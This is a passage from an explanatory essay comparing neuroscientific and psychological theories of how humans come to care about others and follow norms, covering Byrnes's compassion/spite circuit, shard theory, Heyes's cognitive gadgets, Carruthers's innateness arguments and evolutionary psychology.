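No sense organ detects another person's pain, so Byrnes proposes that the inherited circuits rely on the concepts people form of their own feelings. When someone is punched in the stomach, a concept of pain is active in their cortex while they are in pain, so a predictor can learn to connect the two. When they later see someone else get punched, part of the same concept becomes active and the predictor gives a weaker output. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second.

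The difficulty is that the prediction is wrong. The onlooker's stomach is fine, and a predictor that learns from its errors should learn to stop responding. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the predictor has one weight for the concept of pain and another for the presence of another person, both starting at zero. Its output is the sum of the weights for whatever is active. After each event, it changes each active weight w by the rule

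w ← w + 0.5 × (actual pain − output)

The person's own pain counts as 1 when they are hurt. When a friend is hurt, both concepts are active, but the person's own pain is 0. The two events alternate, starting with the person being hurt, and the table gives the output each time the friend is hurt.

| When the predictor learns | First time | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
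| Only during the person's own pain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

A predictor that always learns gives the presence of another person a negative weight, which gradually cancels the response to that person's pain. The response persists and even grows if learning stops whenever the pain is someone else's.

Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem can pull attention towards the body, as an itch does, or away from it. The predictor learns only while a person is attending to their own bodily state. When a face or voice triggers the social attention reflex, attention briefly leaves the body. The person's concepts of feelings can then settle on whatever best fits the rest of the scene, which is about somebody else. At the same moment, a gate opens so that the steering subsystem receives the predictor's output as information about the other person.

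Suppose an employee has a domineering boss, Zoe. One predictor in the employee's brain learns from sights and sounds that conversations with her are stressful, and prepares the employee for them. Another uses concepts of bodily feeling and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The brain can use both predictors, but only the second provides information about Zoe's state of mind.

Byrnes also argues from this scheme that innate social reactions respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, and never to what they see or think. In his account, the steering subsystem has its own signals for pain, warmth and arousal, so it can use a report that Zoe is in pain, but not the fact that she is looking at a saxophone, for which it has no signal.

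The account of attention is the least settled part of the mechanism. Byrnes first illustrated it with a spider that interrupts a daydream about Taylor Swift. He withdrew the example in May 2026 because he decided he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly. He now uses the example of someone reading about an enraged character in a novel. The reader's concept of rage is active but their body is fairly calm, so learning at that moment would train the predictor incorrectly. He does not know which chemical signals would switch the learning off.

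Some people doubt that the brain needs any of this. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that feeling other people's emotions arises by default in mammalian brains, not as a special ability that evolved for its social benefits, and that evolution could then expand it. A comment headed *I expected quite different argument for empathy* gives the additional reason that people are hard to predict, and that the most efficient way to predict someone is to simulate them with one's own brain, which would activate some of the same feelings.

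Byrnes agrees that such simulations are useful and happen by default. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he argues that they don't bring a motive to help, because brains easily learn to have different feelings about similar situations. For example, someone can work out how to pick up tofu with a fork by thinking of feta, without coming to like tofu as much as feta. The top row of the table supports him, but only if the brain learns the difference thoroughly. In that row, the response has fallen only to 0.21 after four rounds, and a slower learner could keep some of it for years. The two views therefore differ on how fast these predictors learn when somebody else is in pain, which can be measured.

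People may also be reacting to others' behaviour rather than to a readout of their feelings. Byrnes points out that an angry person can become angrier on noticing that their opponent is happy and calm. A reader commenting on the essay about learnt reward models suggests that the angry person is responding directly to the opponent's behaviour, which looks like a display of high status. If so, there would be no false prediction to protect. The genome might also supply detectors for smiles and frowns, which would make the readout unnecessary. Byrnes objects that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against a system that relies on faces alone, but a blind child can still hear laughter and crying.

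### A circuit for compassion and spite

Another person's pain can be good or bad news to an observer, so Byrnes adds two more signals. The first indicates whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The second is arousal, a momentary jump in bodily alertness that indicates how much is at stake. In his example, someone likes a neighbour and a boss equally well but is affected more by the boss's mood, because an encounter with the boss matters more.

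He calls the result the compassion / spite circuit. In simplified form,

reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × the other's apparent pleasure

Arousal runs from 0 to 1. The friend-or-enemy setting runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend, and apparent pleasure runs from −1 for agony to +1 for delight. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Arousal | Friend or enemy | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
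|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is in pain | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| The same, with little at stake | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| An enemy is in pain | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.24 |
| An enemy is pleased | 0.8 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.24 |

One circuit produces both compassion and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune), because a friend's pain is punishing and an enemy's pain is rewarding. Through credit assignment, a person learns to relieve the friend's pain and prolong the enemy's.

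Byrnes describes these relationships in words and diagrams, and the real relationships are unlikely to be a simple product. He thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant whoever the other person is, and he suspects arousal is more than one quantity. He also expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of cells that suppress each other, much as separate groups in the hypothalamus handle hunger and fullness. If so, the effects of having an enemy could differ in kind from those of having a friend, not just in sign.

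The theory also has to explain what determines the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes suggests that the setting for a person drifts towards "friend" when good things happen around them, for example when they feed someone who is hungry. He thinks many other innate circuits contribute, but he has not worked out the details. This is a large gap because the setting determines whom someone cares about, which is nearly all of what makes the theory morally interesting.

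Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues that fits the general idea. Rats freed trapped companions, but only when they were on friendly terms with them. He adds that his circuit isn't needed to explain this result, because rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and the squeak itself might be rewarding. If rats have the spiteful half of the circuit, we would expect them to go out of their way to make an enemy suffer, but he knows of no evidence on whether they do.

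Some human behaviour appears to contradict the theory, as when a soldier feels compassion for a wounded enemy or a person admires a rival. When a reader raised such cases, Byrnes proposed that the setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the other person comes to mind. Someone who condemns Genghis Khan's massacres and then praises his leadership in the same sentence would switch from "enemy" to "friend" partway through. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a setting that can change so quickly is compatible with almost any mixture of feelings.

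### Why the same circuit would make people want approval

Wanting other people to be happy is different from wanting their approval. Byrnes originally treated the desire for approval as a separate drive, but he now derives both desires from the compassion / spite circuit by asking when the circuit is most active.

Eye contact is his main example. When Zoe looks at someone, she is probably thinking about them, and her gaze triggers their social attention reflex and raises their arousal. The same is true when she walks up and says "hey". So the circuit tends to respond most strongly to Zoe's feelings when those feelings are about the person she is looking at.

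As an example with invented figures, suppose a child notices a friend's pleasure ten times, each time with a friend-or-enemy setting of 0.9 and an apparent pleasure of 0.5. Eight times, the friend is looking at the child and the child's arousal is 0.8, so the reward is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The other two times, the friend is across the playground and the child's arousal is 0.2, so the reward is 0.09. The total reward is 3.06, of which 2.88, or 94%, came while the friend was looking. Credit assignment would then attach most of the value to the idea "my friend is pleased with me" and much less to "my friend is pleased".

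Byrnes calls the reward from these moments "approval reward", or "sympathy reward" when the other person is not thinking about the one who feels it. When the other person is an enemy, the corresponding terms are "provocation reward", which makes people want to pick fights, and "schadenfreude reward". All four terms describe what a single circuit would do in different situations.

Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the desire for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, though they should usually go together if one circuit produces both. He explains this by differences in what sets off the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to seek approval. Someone who reacts to every distant voice but finds eye contact overwhelming, and so avoids it, would learn more compassion. He suggests that the second pattern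 is common in autism. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal will care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

On this account, people come to follow norms in the same way. A person whose friends admire honesty will find it rewarding to be honest in front of them. The same mechanism would work for almost any norm, including wearing a certain style of jeans, but its effect depends on whose norm it is. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, whom they find impressive, and ignore 40-year-olds.

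It is harder to explain why people enforce norms. A reader objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see the punishment as a sign of honesty, so approval could sustain the custom but something else must have started it. Byrnes answered with a two-stage theory. People first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, as when one sister wants pizza and the other persuades their parents to order sushi. Everyone learns from such cases that getting angry at someone's behaviour shows dislike of it. A person can then show support for honesty by getting angry at liars. Byrnes conceded that he had not worked out how the first stage changes the friend-or-enemy setting.

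Explaining pride takes one more step. Because the predictors respond to thoughts, imagining a friend's admiration should bring a small reward. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this as often as 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing. He thinks this habit also shapes which desires people regard as their own. For example, someone whose friends admire reading would feel true to themselves when staying in with a book, and would attribute a wish to go for a walk to restlessness. If their friends admired the outdoors instead, the same person would disown the wish to read.

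Imagined approval of this kind might keep the child in the earlier example committed to fairness after the smiles stop. It can also influence people who are sure nobody will find out what they did, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may still feel nervous about the large spider inside. But Byrnes does not expect the effect to be fully reliable, and thinks people who are confident of getting away with something will sometimes break the norm.

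Approval reward also has harmful effects. People take credit they don't deserve, hide problems and tell important people what they want to hear. Powerful people can choose their company, so they tend to end up with flatterers, and their importance makes the people around them more eager to please. A group can also come to care intensely about something arbitrary because each member wants the approval of the rest.

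### How sympathy can lead people to look away

The formula gives a person who sees a friend in pain a reward of −0.36. Helping the friend would remove this negative reward, but so would anything else that reduces one of the three factors to zero. Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail, and thinks people are often motivated to bring them about.

- *Not paying attention.* A person who thinks about something else gets no signal at all. Byrnes connects this with compassion fatigue, in which people who work with the traumatised burn out and leave.
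- *Not registering the other as a person.* Someone may concentrate on a disfigurement instead of the face, or see the sufferer as a kind of machine. The social attention reflex then fails to occur.
- *Seeing the other as an enemy.* This reverses the sign. In the table it turns a punishment of 0.36 into a reward of 0.24.
- *Seeing the other as unimportant.* Lower arousal shrinks the punishment, as in the row where little is at stake.
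- *Believing that the other is fine.* The circuit responds to how someone seems to feel, so a comforting story about a slave's contentment works as well as real contentment.

On this account, dehumanisation can be a way to escape sympathy that has become painful, contrary to the common assumption that cruel people lack compassion. Strengthening the circuit could therefore make people look away more often as well as help more often.

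The predictors limit this escape, because people can't usually make themselves believe that a suffering friend is happy. But they can still avoid thinking about the friend, so Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to approval reward, since it is pleasant to picture oneself as a compassionate person. He also mentions anxiety, which draws attention back to a worry, and other social drives such as love. Approval reward comes from the same circuit, but anxiety and the other drives do not, so the theory relies partly on mechanisms outside the circuit to explain ordinary kindness toward people in distress.

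Sympathy can also go wrong even when it is strong. It may lead someone to help one person at the expense of another, or to relieve a friend's distress today in a way that leaves the friend worse off next year. It gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually keeps people from doing such things, because they care what the other person would think of them. People can also feel sympathy for things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears, and anyone good at displaying distress can exploit other people's sympathy.

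### Observations that would count against the proposal

Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could do much to settle whether the theory is right. One reader suggested recording the muscles of the brow and cheek while volunteers thought alternately about a rival's good and bad qualities. If the setting flips between friend and enemy, signs of warmth and hostility should alternate and rarely appear together. Byrnes replied that he could explain either result, because two expressions might overlap on the face even if the underlying cells were never active together, and no experimenter can be sure what a volunteer is thinking about. He is aware of the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, but his reply means that the theory, in its present form, rules out very few behavioural results.

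The hypothesis makes firmer predictions about cells. Byrnes suggests starting from an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination. One destination should respond to voices and touch as well as faces, and also to the thought of an absent companion. If researchers traced all these pathways and found that they never converged, there would be no shared social attention reflex to open the gate.

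Researchers could test the account of learning in a similar way, by recording from a predictor while an animal watched a companion in pain. If the predictor's connections kept changing as usual and its response to the companion's pain still lasted for years, the brain would not need to switch off learning to preserve that response, and the case for empathy by default would become much stronger.

The friend-or-enemy setting should also have its own cells. Switching their activity from "friend" to "enemy" should make a companion's distress rewarding instead of punishing, though the animal would still recognise it. If the switch changed only fixed behaviours such as biting and grooming, and not what the animal would work to bring about, the cells would not fit the theory.

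The claim that sympathy and the desire for approval share a circuit is easier to give up. Byrnes says that the brain could just as well have two, three or seven circuits for the behaviour he attributes to one. An injury that abolished the desire for approval but left sympathy, attention and arousal intact would suggest that there is more than one circuit. Because nobody knows how to tell whether a mouse feels proud, such evidence would have to come from humans.

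## The view that simple rewards and social learning are enough

In Byrnes's theory, the genome has to supply detectors for other people, a way to suspend learning at the right moment and a setting that separates friends from enemies. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, requires less of the genome. They think a few crude rewards, a general learning algorithm and an ordinary human life are enough to make someone care about a friend. In a related account from psychology, *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that children learn from other people how to follow norms and even how to feel about them, starting from abilities that humans largely share with other animals.

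### How a friend could come to matter

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. As *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* retells it, the baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to look for it, and eventually to model where it might be. The genome needs to supply little more than the pleasure of the taste. The rest is a learned influence on the baby's decisions, which Pope and Turner call a shard. A shard is active only in certain contexts. For instance, the sight of the kitchen might activate the juice shard, while a bath might not.

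CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, applies the idea to friendship. With some invented detail, the process goes like this:

1. A girl sits down next to her classmate Maya and tells a joke. Maya smiles, and the smile activates the girl's reward circuitry.
2. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as "I'll sit with Maya" and "I'll tell her a joke".
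3. The effect generalises to similar thoughts, so the girl becomes more likely to save Maya a seat or visit her at home.
4. The girl gets better at predicting what will make Maya smile, which involves thinking about whether Maya is lonely or worried. These thoughts are now active when rewards arrive, so they gain influence too.
5. When the girl imagines two ways of spending Saturday, the friendship shard favours the one in which she expects Maya to be happy. It may have to compete with a shard for watching television.

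Pope and Turner describe the competition in the last step as a kind of bidding. Something similar seems to happen in the lamprey, a fish with a fairly simple brain. In *The Hungry Brain*, the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how separate regions of its brain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest bid through. This supports the idea of bidding, but it isn't evidence that experience forms the parts of the brain that bid.

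A shard can also persist by steering a person away from experiences that would change it. In the example of learners A and B, a learner that never tried keeping its food would have gone on sharing, even though its reward function favoured keeping. People can avoid such experiences deliberately. Someone who cares about her family can foresee that heroin would be very rewarding but would ruin her family life, so she never tries it and the reward never changes what she wants.

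Pope and Turner accept that evolution has some influence on human values. A reader summarised their position as a general learning algorithm plus some evolutionary nudges towards things like friendship and eating when hungry. On this summary, the nudges have barely changed since humans split from chimpanzees, and human values differ from chimpanzee values because humans have a larger version of the algorithm and live in different surroundings. One of the two replied that this was correct. They reject the idea that the genome determines values in a complicated way, partly because of Turner's argument that the genome can't locate learned concepts.

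### Why training would matter more than a list of drives

*Shard Theory: An Overview* describes the theory's aim as explaining how a learner's values depend on its reinforcement schedule, the pattern of rewards it receives. Two children with the same crude reward function could then develop very different values. If one gets smiles for sharing with her brother and the other for outdoing hers, the smiles will strengthen different thoughts in each. Conversely, two learners with somewhat different reward functions could acquire similar values if the same events rewarded them both.

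On this view, anyone who wants to produce human-like values artificially should study how children grow up, and can worry less about copying each innate drive. Pope and Turner add that humans are the only general intelligence known to have acquired values compatible with human ones, so human childhood is the best evidence available. When he introduced Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), the interviewer Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

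One critic objected that people learn to cooperate because they live among others who can reward and punish them, and that a much more powerful being would not face the same pressure. A defender replied that the balance of power matters only through its effect on rewards. Other people's reactions cause reinforcement in a person's brain, and that reinforcement makes the person kinder. The designers of an AI system could supply it directly.

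The reply is right about the mechanism, but it leaves open what makes another person's reaction reinforcing. In the example, the process begins when Maya's smile activates the girl's reward circuitry. If smiles are rewarding from birth, shard theory already includes an innate social drive, and a copy of the training process would have to include it too. If smiles become rewarding only because they predict food and hugs, the theory doesn't need such a drive, but it still has to explain why friendships last after smiles stop predicting those things.

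### Values as concepts that any good learner could acquire

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, claims that most human values are learned concepts, which any sufficiently capable learner could acquire. This is a plausible account of the content of those values. To know what counts as a betrayal or a fair trial, a person has to know a lot about people and institutions. That knowledge can't all come from the genome, and other learners could get it from the same world.

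Beren Millidge defends a similar view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from patterns in language and that acquire good or bad associations in the cortex. This would help explain how people can come to value things they have only heard or read about, such as the independence of judges. Millidge calls the essay speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, though he believes its core point.

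"Acquiring" a value can mean understanding it or caring about it, and Cannell's claim is much easier to defend in the first sense. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the agent that could observe its partner's hunger but got no reward for relieving it rarely passed on food. Millidge accepts that something has to connect concepts to behaviour, and thinks low-level rewards are part of it. The connection might not have to be precise. In normal conditions, a crude detector for mother-like things is enough to attach a gosling to its actual mother. Similarly, a crude reward that tends to occur when a friend is happy could give the concept of a friend's happiness some value. This would support Cannell's claim if the reward occurred in the right circumstances often enough to sustain the attachment.

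### Does concern for others come free?

Millidge has also argued that concern for others needs no special reward. The argument in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* starts from the fact that the cortex can be in an enormous number of states, while the brain has only a few kinds of reward signal. Nobody can experience the reward for every state, so the brain has to learn a reward model, which predicts the reward of a new state from its similarity to familiar ones.

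A good model of the world also compresses what it represents, so it will probably use much of the same pattern of activity for "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged". If the reward model has learned that the first pattern is good, it will tend to rate the second as good too. An animal with purely selfish rewards could then find another animal's pleasure rewarding. Millidge thinks evolution has often reduced this natural empathy, for example towards rivals and members of other groups.

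In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the brain will learn to value getting a hug differently from seeing someone else get one, because only the first brings a reward. He accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but he expects the shared feeling to disappear very quickly unless some evolved mechanism preserves it.

People keep wincing when they see someone else get punched, which seems to support Millidge. Byrnes explains this by saying that a needless wince does almost no harm. Even if a flash of movement is followed by a blow to the stomach only 2% of the time, it is worth tensing up every time, so the brain should be slow to unlearn the reaction. Byrnes guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to deciding when to wince, and that it can therefore draw much finer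 distinctions when judging thoughts. If so, wincing at a punch would be poor evidence that someone cares about the victim.

A reader also argued against Millidge that even a perfect simulation of another mind need not produce sympathy. After a sudden comeback in a strategy game, the reader vividly imagines the opponent's dismay and is delighted by it. A more accurate picture of the opponent's feelings wouldn't change this, since the delight is a reaction to those feelings.

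The most serious challenge to Byrnes came from a reader who agreed that simple spillover would fade but argued that ordinary learning will sustain kindness, because being nice to people brings good results in almost any environment. In a very social species, especially one whose young depend on others for a long time, the well-being of others often predicts one's own. Children who grow up with abuse, where kindness brings them nothing, may learn the opposite.

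Byrnes answered that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once it stops being rewarding. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him as a child, but he began to drive without hesitation when he was old enough. Children also depend on their parents' well-being, yet adolescents are notorious for not being motivated by it. He thinks childhood habits last mainly when adults still find them appealing or have never considered an alternative. Never having considered an alternative can't explain kindness, because everyone has considered being selfish.

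This disagreement depends on whether a child learns a single value for all kind acts or separate values for those that others notice and those that nobody notices. Suppose a kind act reduces a child's reward by 0.3 but brings a smile worth 1 if anyone notices, which happens 60% of the time. If the child learns a single value, it will settle at about 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.3. This is positive, so the child will be kind whether or not anyone is watching. If the child learns separate values, kindness that others notice will be worth 0.7 and kindness that nobody notices will be worth −0.3, so the child will be kind only when others are watching.

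Ordinary rewards can sustain kindness towards people who will never repay it, but only if the learner fails to distinguish this situation from ones where kindness is rewarded. People can usually tell when someone is watching, which supports Byrnes's view. But they also tip in restaurants they will never visit again, so either they don't fully distinguish the situations or something else rewards them, which Byrnes would say is imagined approval.

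In *Innateness in Mind* (2026), the philosopher Peter Carruthers discusses studies of conditioning that complicate the idea that an unrewarded value simply fades. When a signal stops predicting food, an animal stops responding to it, but a single new pairing with food can immediately restore the old response. The animal seems to have kept its original valuation while learning that the signal is worthless in the present context. On this evidence, the simple update rule for Q is wrong, because it erases the old estimate. An adult's childhood concern for others might likewise lie dormant and return when circumstances change. This supports shard theory, in which values are always tied to contexts, but it doesn't show that a dormant concern would motivate anyone in the meantime.

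Carruthers also mentions that children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter come to enjoy it plain. This is closer to the kind of evidence that would support shard theory, because the liking outlasts the reward that created it. But broccoli is food, so eating it may bring other rewards that help preserve the liking.

### How children might learn to follow norms

Heyes starts from a rival theory that the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. They proposed that humans inherit a mechanism specifically for norms. It detects signs of a norm among the people around a child, infers the rule and stores it. It then makes the child want to obey the rule and punish those who break it, both as ends in themselves. Heyes agrees that people often follow norms for their own sake, but she thinks they can learn to do so without such a mechanism.

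She distinguishes "Big Special" inheritance, meaning complex mechanisms that only humans have, from "Small Ordinary" inheritance, meaning adjustments to mechanisms that other animals have too. The small adjustments she lists include better general learning and memory, more attention to faces and voices, more tolerance of others and greater sensitivity to social rewards. These help children learn from other people about everything, including norms.

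Suppose a child in Victorian England gets smiles and attention for standing up when an adult enters the room. Reinforcement learning makes her stand more often, and eventually standing becomes a habit. Heyes adds that the sensation of rising to her feet becomes rewarding in this distinctive situation, because it has occurred there together with the smiles many times. The child now enjoys standing up for an adult and no longer does it to get attention.

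An equally simple process could make young children enforce norms. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events are often unpleasant. Behaviour that follows a norm is usually common, so children feel comfortable around it and are friendlier to people who behave that way. Unusual behaviour makes them uneasy and less friendly. This rewards conformity and punishes deviance, even if the children have no idea of a rule and do not intend to teach anyone.

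Heyes uses this to reinterpret some well-known experiments in which an adult shows a young child how to move an object, and a puppet then moves it differently. Children as young as three often protest, saying things like "No!" or "Must go in there!" Many psychologists take this as a sign that the children understand norms. Heyes thinks the children may just want to restore what they saw a minute earlier, and may have learned that words like "no" and "must" make people stop. She proposes a test in which experimenters first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, the children should then protest when the puppet copies the adult.

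According to Heyes, children also begin in middle childhood to think about what other people expect. Conversation teaches them to interpret vague good and bad feelings as guilt, shame or righteous anger. Guilt is a kind of self-punishment, so a child who feels guilty needs less punishment from others. Heyes compares this way of thinking about norms to literacy. Reading is complex and becomes automatic with practice, but humans invented it too recently to have evolved a dedicated mechanism for it. She calls such culturally inherited abilities "cognitive gadgets".

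She cites brain studies in which volunteers rated faces or music and then learned that other people agreed with them. Their reward systems responded much as they do to food or money. She also cites studies of upbringing, in which Chinese children favoured people they had seen helping others from about the age of three, and German children from about five. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of moral discussions with parents and peers predicts later moral development. These studies of children suggest that culture affects how they reason about norms as well as which norms they learn. They are weaker evidence on whether culture could create the underlying motive.

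Heyes also questions how strongly people want to punish wrongdoers. In laboratory games, many volunteers pay to punish a cheat who has done them no harm. In studies in more natural settings, people in Western populations rarely do this when nobody is watching. The volunteers may be trying to impress the experimenter, in which case their behavior depends on being watched, like that of the child who learned two separate values for kindness.

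A common objection is that evolution would eventually have built such a useful skill into the genome. Heyes replies with research on fear of snakes. Snakes seem to attract people's attention from the start, but people learn and lose their fear of snakes in the same way as other fears. She concludes that evolution tends to change the inputs to learning and the motivation for it, rather than the learning process itself. This is close to Byrnes's division of the brain. Both describe general learning algorithms that work with inherited signals, but they disagree about how elaborate those signals are.

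Heyes explains in her reply to commentators, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2023), that by general learning she means the same algorithm, which may run in different parts of the brain for social and non-social information. Brain scans that reveal a specialised social region would therefore not refute her view. She also agrees with critics who said she had neglected feeling and the motivation to follow norms, and describes herself as "a psychologist of thinking rather than feeling".

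Heyes's account explains how a child comes to stand up for adults or share toys, and how these acts become enjoyable in themselves. It may not explain why the child would mind if a friend were unhappy and no norm were involved. It also relies on smiles and hugs to start the learning, and on a greater human sensitivity to them, which Heyes attributes to genes.

### Carruthers on what makes culture learnable

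Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, accuse Heyes of offering a false choice between learned and innate abilities. An ability can be both learned and, in an important sense, innate if children learn it with a mechanism that evolved for that purpose. So evidence that children learn norms from their culture doesn't settle whether they use such a mechanism to do it.

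In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers begins with emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, including those for hunger, fear, anger and the care of offspring. These systems all produce feelings of goodness or badness, but they learn in different ways. A person may need to try a new food many times before liking it, while vomiting once after eating chicken can make it disgusting for years. This counts against the idea that a single all-purpose learning rule is enough to explain how people acquire their likes and dislikes.

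He then proposes that humans have an additional mechanism, through which believing that something is good makes it feel good. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. Placebos relieve pain, and expecting relief changes activity in the brain's reward networks. In one experiment, children heard statements such as "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" about imaginary groups. The statements alone changed the children's automatic attitudes to the groups, whereas repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not.

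Choosing has a similar effect. People who have to choose between two things they like equally afterwards prefer the one they chose, and this change in preference can last at least three years. Preferences also change when people choose blindly, and in people whose amnesia makes them forget the choice within minutes. Carruthers suggests that people tacitly observe their own choice, infer that the chosen thing must be better, and come to like it more. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation.

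Carruthers thinks this mechanism evolved because people had to adopt the values of their group quickly. Many useful practices have benefits that a newcomer can't see, and others would probably notice if someone only pretended to share the group's values. Once a child believes that the group considers sharing good, sharing starts to feel good, and approval can then strengthen the feeling. A learner without the mechanism could hear the same lessons and know what the group valued without coming to value it.

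This is a problem for the simplest version of shard theory, in which every value starts with a rewarding event. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* makes the related criticism that the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people value, though it finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with research on conditioning. Pope and Turner could treat the mechanism as part of the general learning algorithm, but then a copy of the training process would have to include it too.

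It is doubtful whether the mechanism counts against Heyes. It works for wine and pain as well as for norms, and Carruthers himself is unsure whether it vindicates believers in innateness. He argues that it isn't a by-product of general intelligence, but his support is weak, since he says only that he knows of no evidence that cleverer people have stronger placebo responses. He also notes that researchers have barely looked for the effect in other animals. Because the mechanism would make a cruel custom feel as good as a kind one, it can't be what makes people care about each other.

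Carruthers relies on inherited goodwill towards members of one's own group. Toddlers spontaneously help adults by picking up things the adults have dropped. Rewarding toddlers for this makes them help less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they help to get rewards. They also seem just as pleased when someone else helps the adult. Adults who have joined an arbitrary group in an experiment favour its members. The more they favour them, the more active their ventral striatum is when another member receives something good.

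These findings suggest that toddlers care about the outcome, but by then they have had more than a year of hugs and smiles. A follower of Heyes could say that the outcome has become rewarding, just as standing up did for the Victorian child. Studies of younger infants might settle the matter, but Heyes and Carruthers interpret them differently. Heyes cites evidence that infants prefer a helpful puppet for the same reasons they approach attractive objects, while Carruthers sees this preference as an early sign of social motives. The most famous of these studies recently failed to replicate across many laboratories, although Carruthers points to positive results from other experiments.

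### What the parties disagree about

These researchers all think that people are born with some rewards but not with a complete set of values. Pope and Turner accept that evolution nudges people towards friendship. Heyes includes sensitivity to social rewards among her small adjustments. Carruthers adds emotional systems and group loyalty, and Byrnes adds the compassion / spite circuit. They disagree about how many drives there are and how specifically social those drives need to be.

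Part of this disagreement is about wording. If a baby finds smiles rewarding before smiles have predicted anything else, Heyes can call that a small adjustment and Byrnes can call it a social drive. But a reward for smiles also differs from a reward for another person's apparent happiness. A child with only the first should find a friend's polite, forced smile nearly as rewarding as a genuine one, while a child with the second should find it much less rewarding after realising that the friend is miserable.

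The practical disagreement is about whether a rough substitute for the human reward function would produce much the same values. In the earlier example, sharing meant giving up 0.3 of a portion, so a learner that counted its companion's meal at 0.4 would share just as reliably as one that counted it at 0.5. If sharing meant giving up 0.45, only the second would share. A substitute could therefore seem to work perfectly in everyday life but fail when kindness required a larger sacrifice.

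Pope and Turner answer that by the time helping requires a sacrifice, the learner may have a well-established friendship shard, which favours helping even where the original reward would not. Byrnes, however, expects continued learning to bring the learner's wants back into line with its rewards. A rough substitute is good enough only if learned values persist despite further training by the reward function.

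## The view that the cortex also inherits social knowledge

Byrnes and the defenders of shard theory disagree about how elaborate human rewards are, but both assume that the cortex starts life without stored knowledge of people. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think people inherit much more than rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* calls their position massive modularity, the view that the mind consists of many specialised parts, each evolved to meet a particular challenge that human ancestors faced, and that these parts typically contain innate concepts. If the cortex houses some of these parts, connecting a perfect copy of the human reward circuits to a blank learner would still leave out some of what people inherit.

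Other people speak of "evolutionary pretraining". AI developers often train a network on a large body of data and then adapt it to a new task, which it learns faster because of the earlier training. On this analogy, evolution did the first round of training, so a baby's cortex can do useful things before the baby has had any experience.

### Why inherited motives might need inherited concepts

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, start from a premise that Byrnes accepts, that the senses cannot detect value. The same infant is precious to its mother and food to a predator. A newborn's brain cannot learn which of these attitudes to take from patterns in what it sees and hears, however well it finds them, so it has to supply the value itself. A weakness of Byrnes's appeal to Hume's law was that it concerned logic. Tooby and colleagues apply the same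 idea to learning by asking whether a given procedure with given inputs could ever produce a given preference.

Tooby and colleagues then argue that a motive can't work without a concept of its object. An animal that prefers to keep away from snakes must recognise snakes, estimate how far away they are, and rate short distances as worse than long ones. The part that recognises snakes is already a crude concept of a snake. Similarly, jealousy needs a way to recognise a sexual rival. People also judge food, friends and mates by very different standards, so a program that applied the standards for food to friends would choose badly. They conclude that there must be many inherited concepts.

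Proponents of this view also point to childhood fears. Children in American cities often come to fear snakes, spiders and the dark but rarely cars, stoves or stairs, which are more likely to hurt them. A learner that tracked only local dangers should show the opposite pattern. However, as Heyes's discussion of snakes suggested, the observed pattern could also arise if children inherit only a tendency to notice certain shapes and learn the fear in the ordinary way.

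The argument about objects is sound, but it doesn't establish where in the brain the concepts are or how rich they must be. Tooby and colleagues expect evolution to use the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right thing and to leave the rest to learning. A crude snake detector in the brainstem would be enough, without involving the cortex. The argument is stronger for things with no distinctive look or sound, such as a rival or a cheat. For these, either the genome specifies the concept in some other way or the brain builds it from simpler components.

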